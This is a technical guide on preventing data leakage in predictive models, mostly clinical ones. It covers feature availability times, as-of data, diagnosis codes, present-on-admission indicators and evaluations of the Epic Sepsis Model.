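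In the same review, Hossain and colleagues obtained a better estimate by adding diagnostic markers, which leak the outcome, to otherwise identical models. Accuracy was between 92.5% and 97.5% without the markers and rose by 1.25 to 7.5 points with them, depending on the model. The gain could hardly have been larger because accuracy had so little room to improve, but the experiment does not support a general figure of 15 points. The review also has no evidence on temporal leakage, because the studies did not report enough dates.

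The rule for proxies has a more basic weakness. Hossain and colleagues look for a correlation of at least 0.85, in either direction, between a feature and a diagnostic marker. In the public dataset, blood urea and measures of red blood cells correlated with the markers at only about 0.5 to 0.6. The reviewers still gave them the highest proxy score, reasoning that several such features together reflect the same kidney damage.

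That decision is reasonable, and a threshold for single features can't replace it. Three features that are uncorrelated with one another and each have a correlation of 0.55 with creatinine would all pass the threshold easily, but together they would account for 3 × 0.55², or about 91%, of the variation in creatinine. Their best combination would have a correlation of about 0.95 with it. Real kidney measurements are correlated with one another, so three of them would account for less of the variation, but a model may include dozens of these measurements.

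The number 0.85 is also poorly justified. Hossain and colleagues defend it with the variance inflation factor, a measure of how redundant a feature is, and state that a correlation of 0.85 gives a factor above 6.7. Their formula, 1/(1 − *r*²), gives 3.6.

A correlation also can't show whether a feature suits the task. The reviewers mark creatinine as leakage even in studies where they say it was measured before the outcome. But a normal creatinine result today may be a good predictor of kidney disease in five years. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* cites the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which uses filtration rate and urine albumin to estimate the risk of later kidney failure in people who already have kidney disease. Both are diagnostic markers for the disease, but the equation predicts kidney failure, which is a different and later outcome.

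That review sorts studies by their timing instead. A study counts as predicting the future only if it has an identifiable prediction time, uses features available by then, has an outcome that occurs afterwards, and covers an identifiable follow-up period. Of 169 studies, only 46 had a component that met these criteria, 122 classified patients' current condition, and one was ambiguous. Of the 46, 17 predicted new kidney disease, 24 predicted how existing disease would progress, and five combined forecasting with classification. A study did not qualify just because its title included the word "prediction" or it used a neural network designed for sequences. These criteria would not catch every outcome proxy, but they separate the two uses of creatinine, which the correlation threshold cannot do.

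### A declared observation time for student records

Universities face a similar problem when they predict who will drop out, because a finished student record includes what happened after the time of prediction. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics* (Paz, 2025) presents CAPIRE, a framework for building features from such records. Its users first declare an observation time (VOT in the paper), then build features only from what the university knew by then.

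CAPIRE groups features into students' social background, their situation at entry, their progress through courses, and wider conditions such as university policies and the economy. It includes grades and course attempts only up to the observation time. Paz rules out credits earned later and the number of semesters completed, which is nearly equivalent to whether the student left. The same cutoff should apply to averages over other students. For example, developers should calculate a course's failure rate only from results available by the observation time.

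Paz applied the framework to 1,343 engineering students, about 57% of whom dropped out, and sorted them into 13 types of trajectory. Students in one type had few academic difficulties but a high dropout rate. This is evidence that useful patterns remain after the cut, though grouping students doesn't measure how much a leaking feature would have inflated a prediction.

Setting an observation time prevents leakage from values recorded after it, but Paz's description of it as preventing leakage "by construction" is too strong as a general claim. A student may stop attending in April and be recorded as a dropout only the following year. If the observation time is in June, the model can use the absence of exam attempts since April, although the student has already left. A university that wants to persuade students to stay would have to define dropout by the last sign of activity, or exclude students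 who have already stopped attending.

Horse racing has less ambiguous outcomes but the same mixture of early and late data. *Leakage-aware pre-event machine learning evaluation for horse-race prediction under temporal validation* notes that racing databases hold the jockey, the distance and past results alongside finishing positions, payouts and final odds. Odds keep changing as people bet, so a model that must predict an hour before the start cannot have the final odds. They are the easiest late data to miss because they look like a forecast made before the race.

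### A completed specification

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need a blood transfusion after a hip replacement. The specification might look like this.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Prediction time | When the patient leaves the operating theatre |
| Frequency | Once per operation |
| Eligible patients | Adults booked for a planned hip replacement |
| Outcome | A transfusion of red blood cells on the ward |
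| How it gets recorded | A nurse scans the blood bag at the bedside, and the time of the scan dates the outcome |
| Horizon | From two hours after the patient leaves theatre until midnight on the third day after the operation |
| Who acts | Blood bank staff |
| What they can still change | How many matched units of blood they keep ready for the patient |

The amount of blood lost during the operation is a legitimate candidate feature. The anaesthetist typically enters the figure at 10:50 and the patient leaves theatre at 11:00, so the figure is available before the prediction time and *a*(*j*) ≤ *t* holds. Nor is it a proxy for the outcome, because many patients who lose a fair amount of blood recover without a transfusion.

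Now suppose the blood bank asks for the prediction at 18:00 on Monday, to plan the next day's stock. Every other row of the table stays the same. The blood-loss figure will not exist for nearly 17 hours, so it is illegitimate. A haemoglobin result from a clinic visit the week before is legitimate at either time.

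## Establish when each value became available

The blood-loss figure is a legitimate feature for the transfusion model only if the anaesthetist has entered it by the time the patient leaves theatre at 11:00. Suppose she measures the loss at 10:50 but enters it at 11:20, after handing the patient over. The record may still show 10:50, because the form records when she took the measurement. A developer who relies on that time will train the model on a figure that won't be available when the model is used.

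The availability rule compares the time a value became available with the prediction time. The specification gives only the prediction time, so developers have to find the availability time by learning what each date in the database refers to. A single value can have half a dozen dates.

### The times attached to one value

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the times a hospital may record for a laboratory test, from the doctor's order to the validated result. Here is an invented example for a morning blood test.

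| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:10 | A doctor orders the test |
| 06:45 | A nurse takes the sample |
| 08:20 | The laboratory enters a preliminary result |
| 08:30 | The prediction system receives the preliminary result |
| 11:05 | The laboratory corrects and validates the result |
| 11:15 | The prediction system receives the corrected result |

Research extracts typically contain the sample time and the time of the final result, but not the time when the preliminary result became available, which in this case is 08:30. A developer who treats the sample time as the availability time will give a model running at 07:00 a result that did not exist until 08:20. The error can be much larger for bacterial cultures, which often take more than a day to turn positive.

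Albu and colleagues advise developers to date features by when the blood test result entered the system, but outcomes by when the nurse took the blood sample, because the blood reflects the patient's condition at that moment. Developers of a model that predicts kidney injury may therefore need both times for the same result.

Times that people type in are less dependable. In one example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse records wound care at 10:13 and gives the time of the visit as 08:20. In another, a nurse finishes a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software fills in 08:00, the start of the shift. If a large share of the times in a column fall exactly on the hour, developers should suspect that software filled them in. Albu and colleagues suggest changing such times to the end of the shift if the feature is worth keeping.

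The recorded date can also be later than when someone entered the original value, because many systems show only when an entry was last changed. If a patient moved house in 2019, the extract may contain the new address, dated 2019, but not the address that a model would have seen in 2017.

### Auditing a feature

Developers should take every feature through the same steps, including features that look harmless.

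1. List every table and column that the code reads to compute the feature.
2. Find out what the date beside each value means, from the documentation and from the people who enter the data. Practice may differ between wards.
3. Look for the time of entry. If the extract lacks it, ask whether the original system keeps it.
4. Check whether later changes overwrite the value and whether earlier versions survive.
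5. Add the delay before the value reaches the system that makes the prediction.
6. Write down the availability time, or a rule for calculating it, along with the evidence. Then compare it with the prediction time.

Reading some complete records in chronological order also helps. Albu and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of admissions for impossible sequences, such as intensive care data dated before the patient reached intensive care. Mistakes with time zones or with linking tables can shift thousands of dates at once and are hard to see in summary statistics.

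### Diagnosis codes without dates

Some values have no usable date. The best-studied are the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign from the International Classification of Diseases, mainly for billing. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (December 2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well these codes alone could predict death in hospital. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and included 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. Of these admissions, 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. The abstract gives 8,573 deaths, a difference that should hardly affect the results.

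Ramadan and colleagues withheld vital signs, laboratory values and drugs from the models. They split the admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also had an admission in the training set. The AUROC on the test set was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. Published models that used far more information from the same database had scored lower. In a preprint from August 2025, the models also received each patient's age and sex and scored about the same, so the codes were evidently enough to produce these scores.

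These scores are explained by the codes that raised the predicted risk the most. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. A code for bleeding around the brain with deep coma had the largest estimate, 390, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 29 to 5,284. The other two models relied heavily on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

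XGBoost also used a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, its 17th most important feature. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors have time to document such a minor injury when the patient is otherwise stable. If so, a developer who deleted only the codes for serious conditions would leave some hindsight in the data.

The experiment doesn't show how much lower the AUROC would be with only the codes that staff could have known by the second day, for example. MIMIC-IV contains only the final codes for each stay, with no log of changes, so nobody can use it to reconstruct the codes available earlier. The AUROC of 0.976 measures how well the codes on a completed bill identify patients who died, which is reason enough to distrust a similar score from a model with the same inputs.

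Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with the most cited per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission, although the paper that introduced MIMIC-IV explains that trained staff determine these codes "after reviewing signed patient notes".

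Those 37 studies may not be equally compromised, since a model that adds a diabetes code to 50 vital signs depends less on codes than one built entirely on them. Ramadan and colleagues stress that their evidence covers only the MIMIC databases. They suspect, but have not measured, that the error is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which are harder for outsiders to check.

Doctors know some diagnoses early. Ramadan and colleagues mention broken limbs and burns, which are usually obvious on arrival, and chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, which are often already on record from earlier visits. But a patient with only unexplained abdominal pain recorded at admission may have codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest by the end of the stay.

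To use the early diagnoses properly, a developer needs a source that shows they were recorded early. Codes from previous admissions can work if nobody revises them later in a dispute with an insurer. So can the problem list, a list of diagnoses that doctors update during care, if the system dates each entry. These dates are suitable for features but can be unreliable for dating the start of an illness. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a manual check of 25 patients with non-fatal cardiac events, in which only 36% had the right date. Staff had often added the diagnosis days later, or it was already listed from a previous event.

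### Present-on-admission indicators

In some countries, coders mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. *Coding mechanisms for diagnosis timing in the International Classification of Diseases* gives the example of a man with diabetes who enters hospital for osteoarthritis and has a heart attack during his stay. His diabetes and osteoarthritis count as present on admission, but the heart attack doesn't. HCAI, California's health data agency, has hospitals enter Y for yes, N for no, U for unknown or W for clinically undetermined.

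The indicator records when a condition existed, not when anyone knew about it. Keeping only the codes marked Y would therefore remove many of the worst ones, such as a brain death on day five, but would still leave some that were unknown at admission. The official US definition, quoted in ICD10monitor's *When Inpatient Claims Are Impacted by Outpatient Services*, requires the condition to be "present at the time the order for inpatient admission occurs". If a scan on day four reveals a tumour that was there on day one, its code gets a Y, and a model running on day one would have a diagnosis that no doctor had yet made. Ramadan and colleagues add that coders assign the indicator only after they have assigned the code, so the indicator arrives late too.

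Coders also make mistakes. Triep, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic value and reliability of the present-on-admission indicator in different diagnosis groups*, had a coding specialist and a medical expert judge whether 134 diagnoses of leg thrombosis, pressure ulcers and delirium at a hospital in Bern were present on admission. The expert, who read the complete records, served as the standard. The specialist recognised 92% of the conditions that were present on admission but only 73% of those that arose later. The specialist therefore judged 12 of the 44 later conditions to be present on admission, including eight of the 23 cases of delirium.

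Triep and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.71 for all diagnoses together, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa calculated from their published counts is 0.67. They judged the indicator good enough for comparing groups of patients but not reliable enough for individual patients. A prediction model would use it for individual patients.

Results from Korea look worse but are harder to interpret. *Accuracy assessment of patient safety incident (PSI) codes and present-on-admission (POA) indicators* covers 1,032 cases in which reviewers confirmed that a patient was harmed in hospital. Only 90 (8.7%) had a matching code marked as not present on admission. The remaining cases include both missing codes and wrong indicators, so they don't give an error rate for the indicator alone.

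In the United States, payment may also affect the entries, because CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, considers the indicator when it pays for certain complications. The indicators can legitimately be used to compare hospitals, because those comparisons look back at finished stays, so it doesn't matter that the codes come late. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* reports that they modestly improved models that adjust death and readmission rates for how ill patients were on arrival.

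### Why the final value cannot stand in for an earlier one

A value's original date does not show when the current value became available if someone has since changed it. Suppose the patient's reason for admission is recorded as "abdominal pain" on Monday, and a clerk changes it to "septic shock" on Friday because her condition got worse. The database may now show "septic shock" with Monday's date, so the field reveals the outcome to the model.

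Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, found both misleading dates and overwritten values in data for British electricity auctions. Traders use weather-based forecasts, and the archive labels each forecast with the time the weather model started. The vendor publishes the forecast hours later and keeps changing it for a while. One widely available forecast, labelled 06:00 UTC, typically came out at about 09:33 UTC. The day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 British time, so this forecast typically came out before the close in winter (09:50 UTC) but after it in summer (08:50 UTC).

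A developer who selects the latest forecast with an issue time before the auction closes would therefore pick one that had not yet been published on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so a spot check in January would find almost no errors.

The error may not show up in the score either. Alfalah compared the forecasts selected in this way with those that were already final when the auction closed. The wrongly selected forecasts appeared between 9% less accurate and 24% more accurate, depending on the quantity, weather model, auction and season. An unavailable value is illegitimate even when it makes the model look worse, because the model will get different inputs once deployed.

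The archive keeps only the latest figures for actual electricity generation and consumption. Alfalah downloaded the same series in June and October 2026 and found changes to figures that were up to 32 days old at the first download. The typical change was 0.2–0.3% for demand, 0.9% for wind and 4.4% for solar. These changes are small, but they exclude any revisions made in the first hours after publication, which the archive doesn't record. Economists have long had the same problem with official statistics, and Alfalah cites work from 2002 showing that forecasts can look more accurate than they are when researchers evaluate them on revised data.

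### Building as-of data

The remedy is to keep every version of a value, with its time of entry, instead of overwriting it. Developers can use these as-of data to reconstruct what was visible at any past moment. A point-in-time join then gives a prediction made at time *t* the version *v* with the latest entry time *e*(*v*) that satisfies *e*(*v*) ≤ *t*. If there is no such version, the value must stay missing.

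Suppose a nurse takes blood from a patient at 06:00 on Monday to test for bacteria. The laboratory enters three versions of the result, and the model runs at noon on Tuesday and Wednesday.

| Result | Entered | Prediction on Tuesday, 12:00 | Prediction on Wednesday, 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth so far | Tuesday, 08:10 | Use this version | Out of date |
| Bacteria present, type unknown | Wednesday, 09:30 | Not yet entered | Use this version |
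| *E. coli* | Thursday, 14:00 | Not yet entered | Not yet entered |

An ordinary database would contain only the final result, "*E. coli*", and perhaps the time the sample was taken on Monday. Joining on that time would give both predictions the final result, even though the laboratory had found nothing as of Tuesday.

The table assumes that the model can read an entry immediately. If the model reads from a copy that the hospital refreshes at 02:00 each night, Tuesday's prediction gets no result and Wednesday's gets "no growth so far". The join should then use the time each version reached the copy.

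When a test is repeated, the developer should first find the latest visible version of each measurement, then choose the most recent measurement. If the laboratory corrects Monday's potassium result on Wednesday, the correction is the newest entry, but Tuesday's sample is still the more recent measurement. This requires each record to store both when the fact was true (valid time) and when the system recorded it (transaction time).

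Companies often keep features in a feature store, a database that serves the same features for training and for live predictions. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) describes one that stores, with each record, both the time the value applies to and the time the store created the record. Its lookups also allow for each source's expected delay. This is sensible, but someone has to keep the expected delays up to date. The delay for one of Alfalah's forecasts grew from 2.68 hours in late 2021 to 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. The forecast now arrives too late for the summer auction almost every day, and a lookup that assumed the old delay would have begun to leak without any change to its code.

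To test the reconstruction, Albu and colleagues recommend processing a complete admission all at once and then again step by step, adding data only up to the time of each prediction. Both runs should produce the same features. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering that automates a similar check. The check adds or removes events at or after time *t* and requires a feature's value at *t* to stay the same. Among other errors, the system's developers found a counter that included payments made in the same millisecond as the payment under review.

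Neither test can detect a wrong timestamp. If the wound-care entry made at 10:13 is stamped 08:20, both tests will accept it as available at 09:00. Comparing the data with the inputs a live system receives at 09:00 would show that the entry was not yet there.

Limiting the data to values available at prediction time also leaves in proxies for the outcome that were recorded by then. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) mentions unplanned tests, which a doctor may have ordered because they were worried about the patient.

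Many organisations have already overwritten their old values. Alfalah advises them to "audit the past, record the future". For past data, developers can limit themselves to values that were already final at prediction time. This is safe but discards some values that a live model would have had. In the electricity data, it often meant using a forecast six hours older. For new data, developers can save each version as it arrives.

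### Computed features and missing provenance

A computed feature becomes available only when its last source does. If feature *f* combines sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

*a*(*f*) = max{*a*(*s*₁), …, *a*(*s*ₙ)}.

A risk score that combines age, a pulse entered at 08:05 and a blood result entered at 09:40 becomes available at 09:40, plus any time needed to calculate it. Any feature that uses the score is unavailable until then.

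Lê and colleagues build this rule into their student models. For each group of features, their program notes the latest date in the records it read and stops if that date falls after the cut-off. They also included later data on purpose to measure its effect. For predictions due on day 7, this raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.967, and adding only the later assessment records raised it to 0.962. Even with seven more weeks of data, their best legitimate model reached only 0.860, on day 56.

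The dataset does not show when marks were released, and Lê and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume each one was visible at submission. They recommend excluding such fields unless someone is willing to make the assumption explicit.

A feature that summarises a period becomes available only when the period ends, even if its last event came earlier. If the last fall on a ward on Monday happens at 15:00, the day's count is still not final until midnight. *EventGPT* (2026), a model of bank customers' histories, dates each daily location summary by the last location signal of the day, although nobody knows at that moment that no more signals will follow. This timing makes no difference there because every history stops at the end of a month, but it would matter for a model that runs in the evening.

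Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, found that a public benchmark gave models answers too early. The models had to predict, for example, how a user's listening would divide among music genres, and could use past answers as inputs. According to the documentation, each answer summarised the week after its date. Wang and colleagues compared the answers with the underlying events and found that in three of the four datasets each answer covered a single day, about five days after its date. The benchmark gave the answer to the models immediately after that date. When they withheld each answer until its period had ended, every method that used past answers scored 3% to 17% lower, and the ranking of methods changed.

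The rule for computed features requires provenance, the record of which source fields went into a feature and when each was written. Without it, the latest of those times can't be determined. Khezrimotlagh (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, tried to work around missing dates by using only the first five diagnosis and first five procedure codes of each visit, assuming that later positions might contain later information. The study does not test whether the codes are in chronological order. The restricted features also included a score for other illnesses, apparently calculated from all the visit's diagnosis codes, so the excluded codes could still affect the model through the score. The best AUROC with these features was only 0.560, so any leakage helped the model little, but the restriction doesn't show that the information was available early.

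Rejecting features without provenance by default is reasonable, because developers who are careful about most of their data can still miss a leaking feature. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its developers limited laboratory results and drugs to those hours and excluded diagnosis codes because they could not verify when the codes became available. A second audit then found that the previous version of the model had received the total length of the stay, which was stored alongside age and sex. They removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

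A strict rule also excludes useful information, such as a diabetes code that had probably been on record for years. As a compromise, Albu and colleagues suggest assigning an undated value the latest time it could have had. A diagnosis code then becomes available at the end of the admission, so it can't affect predictions during that stay but can be used in the next one. For drug orders that have a date but no time, they suggest the end of the day, or noon if doctors place nearly all orders in the morning. Using noon keeps more data, but a model that runs at 13:00 would receive orders that a doctor placed at 16:00.

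## Judge features that reflect treatment or a clinician's suspicion

An antibiotic order can satisfy the availability rule for a sepsis model and still exist only because a doctor already suspects an infection. Blood cultures, extra monitoring and specialist consultations raise the same problem. They can predict the outcome well and early enough, partly because a clinician already suspected it.

Sometimes the decision to order a test predicts a patient's outcome better than the result does. A blood test in the middle of the night, for example, suggests that someone was worried about the patient. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with normal counts from tests done at unusual times.

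Suppose doctors suspect infection in 60% of the patients who have one and 10% of those who don't. They order a blood culture for 90% of the patients they suspect and 5% of the others, so 56% of infected patients and 13.5% of the rest have a culture order. A model with this order as its only feature has an AUROC of (1 + 0.56 − 0.135)/2, or about 0.71. The doctors' own suspicion would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.10)/2 = 0.75. The model looks moderately useful, but it only recovers part of what the doctors already suspected.

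### The early Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes to warn staff before sepsis begins, and its features include antibiotics.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this range is a 95% confidence interval from studies at three sites. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

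Leakage may not explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two teams defined and dated sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their recognition proxy, or sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

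Each stay received the highest score that the model had given within the permitted period. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

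Before the first order, the model was no better than guessing. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same rate as among all patients. In 85% of septic stays, the first order came before the patient met the criteria. A test that includes every prediction made until the patient meets the criteria therefore credits the model with many warnings that came after a doctor had acted.

The model also had less information to work with when its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so the fall does not measure how much it relied on those orders. In septic stays, the record typically contained 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared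 with 0.15 for Epic's model.

The scoring method may also have lowered the AUROC. For patients with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders, the evaluation included every score until discharge. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, while half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours. A longer period gives the model more chances to produce a high score, which might explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

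### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own records. According to the company, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. They defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, a set of criteria that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, a drop of 0.01 to 0.03 at each health system. Among patients the model flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before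 clinicians recognized sepsis, as measured by that first order.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.47 from Michigan because the patients, the definition of sepsis and the list of orders differ. For a fairer comparison, Wong and colleagues also ran the original version in the background on the same visits. The new version scored higher at every health system, and it still performed moderately well before clinicians recognized sepsis, while the original did not. Local tuning gave the new version an advantage, but the improvement seems real.

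The scores may still overstate how well the new version performs. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. This excluded patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated, who would have had the most to gain from a warning.

The alerts were also live during the study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and so helped create the outcome the model had predicted. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff had already been getting alerts from the original version, and those could have had the same effect.

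The AUROC also depends on whether researchers count visits or predictions. The figures above count each visit once. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each prediction separately, by whether the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate these models by patient, which is an incomplete test of a system that issues scores all day. At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues chose, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours.

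### Three problems that date checks miss

In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems with predictions from clinical records. Only one of these, the use of late values, breaks the availability rule.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Values arrive after prediction time | A discharge code in a prediction made at admission | Use as-of data |
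| Clinicians' judgment affects the features | A lactate test outside the usual schedule | Find out why the value exists, and test the model on the period before anyone suspected the outcome |
| Clinicians' judgment affects the outcome | The first antibiotic dose as the start of sepsis | State what the recorded outcome means clinically and how staff confirm it |
| Treatment changes the outcome | Early antibiotics that prevent a death | State that the prediction assumes usual care |

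As-of data will still include an unplanned lactate test, because the order really was visible at prediction time. Yang and colleagues work out when such an action is informative. Let *b*₁ be the share of cases in whom clinicians suspect the outcome, and *b*₀ the share of non-cases. Let *q*₁ be the share of suspected patients for whom they take the action, and *q*₀ the share of unsuspected ones. If the action depends on the patient's condition only through the clinicians' suspicion, the difference between its frequency in cases and in non-cases is

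(*q*₁ − *q*₀)(*b*₁ − *b*₀).

For the invented culture orders, this is 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425, the gap between 56% and 13.5%. In a hospital that takes a culture from every patient on arrival, *q*₁ equals *q*₀ and the order is uninformative. The full formula compares patients whose other features are the same. Under the same assumption, Yang and colleagues prove that the model's output gives no new information to someone who already knows the clinicians' assessment and the model's other features.

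An outcome can depend on clinicians' judgment, as when a study dates sepsis by the first antibiotic dose. The model then learns to predict when doctors treat sepsis, which may not be when patients develop it. Formal criteria can also date sepsis later than clinicians would start treating it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A warning several hours before that onset could therefore still come too late to help.

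Treatment can also make an accurate prediction misleading. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would die without early antibiotics and 10% with them, and doctors give them to a random 90% of the group. The recorded death rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. A model that predicts 12% is correct under usual care, but a doctor who reads this as a low risk and withholds the antibiotics would raise the risk to 30%.

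Developers often cite how early a model's warnings come, but a long lead over the recorded event is no proof of usefulness. If *t*ₐ is the time of the alert, *t*ᵣ the time of the recognition proxy and *t*ₑ the time of the recorded event, then

*t*ₑ − *t*ₐ = (*t*ᵣ − *t*ₐ) + (*t*ₑ − *t*ᵣ).

Suppose a surgeon orders a scan at 10:00 for every patient who will have a complication and for nobody else. The model uses these orders to raise an alert for each of these patients at 11:00, and staff record the complications at 19:00. The model has an AUROC of 1 and its alerts come eight hours before the complications are recorded, but an hour after the surgeon ordered the scans.

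### Testing the model before anyone suspects the outcome

For a model meant to work before clinicians suspect anything, Yang and colleagues recommend testing only the predictions made before a recognition proxy. Developers should choose the proxy before they see the results.

A note that mentions a suspected complication usually comes closest to when clinicians recognized it, but doctors write such notes inconsistently and sometimes late. Test orders have clearer times, though some are for routine screening. Treatment usually starts later, and a diagnosis code may follow by days. A later proxy for recognition leaves more time for clinicians' suspicion to shape the data the model uses.

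The choice of proxy affected the results in Michigan. When Kamran and colleagues used only blood cultures, the Epic model's AUROC was 0.53, and when they used only fluids, it was 0.61. Fewer than a third of septic stays had an order for fluids, so using that order as the cutoff removed no data for most septic patients. Developers should therefore repeat the test with other plausible proxies and report how they handled routine orders and patients with no order at all. The result will still depend on the proxy, because a nurse may have been worried for an hour before anyone ordered a test.

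Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the drop in score as a measure of how much clinical judgment contributed. The restriction changes which patients and predictions are in the test, and how common the outcome is.

Suppose a model uses only routine vital signs, and 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Sixty of the 100 are plainly ill on arrival, and doctors order cultures for only these 60 before the model first runs. The model ranks these 60 above a random non-case 95% of the time, and the other 40 only 65% of the time. For all 100 cases, the AUROC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83. Excluding patients who already have a culture order leaves only the 40 harder cases. The AUROC falls to 0.65 and the outcome rate falls from 10% to about 4%, although the model never used an order.

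Kamran and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including only patients who had a score before the first order. The restricted predictions still came earlier and used records that contained less data.

The restricted score is the one that matters if the model has to work before clinicians recognize the condition. Measuring how much the orders contribute requires refitting the model without them and testing both versions on the same patients at the same times. Even with every order removed, other features can still reflect a clinician's suspicion. A worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often, which increases the number of readings, and a lactate value is on record only if someone asked for the test.

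If developers want to make the stronger claim that their model recognises a deterioration before staff do, Yang and colleagues require an independent judgment of when the deterioration became recognisable. In their example, reviewers judge whether patients on the third day after major pancreatic surgery have departed from the expected recovery. The reviewers see only what was on record by 06:00 and do not know who later had complications.

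Suppose the reviewers judge that one patient's problem was not recognisable at 06:00 but was by 12:00, and the surgeon orders a scan at 18:00. An alert at 14:00 would be evidence that the model recognised the problem four hours before the proxy, the scan order. An alert at 05:00 would be a forecast, because the problem was not yet recognisable. If the alert came at 09:00, nobody could tell whether the problem was already recognisable. Yang and colleagues present no data, so we don't yet know how often reviewers would agree.

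### Predictions from hospital bills

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict outcomes mainly from what clinicians and hospitals did. They used 42,896,026 admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model received demographic and admission details and every charge from the first calendar day, including charges for tests, drugs and procedures. It had no test results, vital signs or notes.

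The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models that used full medical records had scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders".

The comparison is rough because the full-record results came from different patients at two hospitals, and those models had 24 hours of data. For a patient admitted at 23:30, the billing model had only half an hour of data.

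Similar scores also do not prove that the full-record models rely on clinicians' actions. Very ill patients tend to have both abnormal test results and many charges, so a model limited to test results and vital signs might have scored just as well. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could not check this because their billing data contained neither. Their scores are more useful as a benchmark. The researchers argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should do better than one that uses only records of what clinicians have done.

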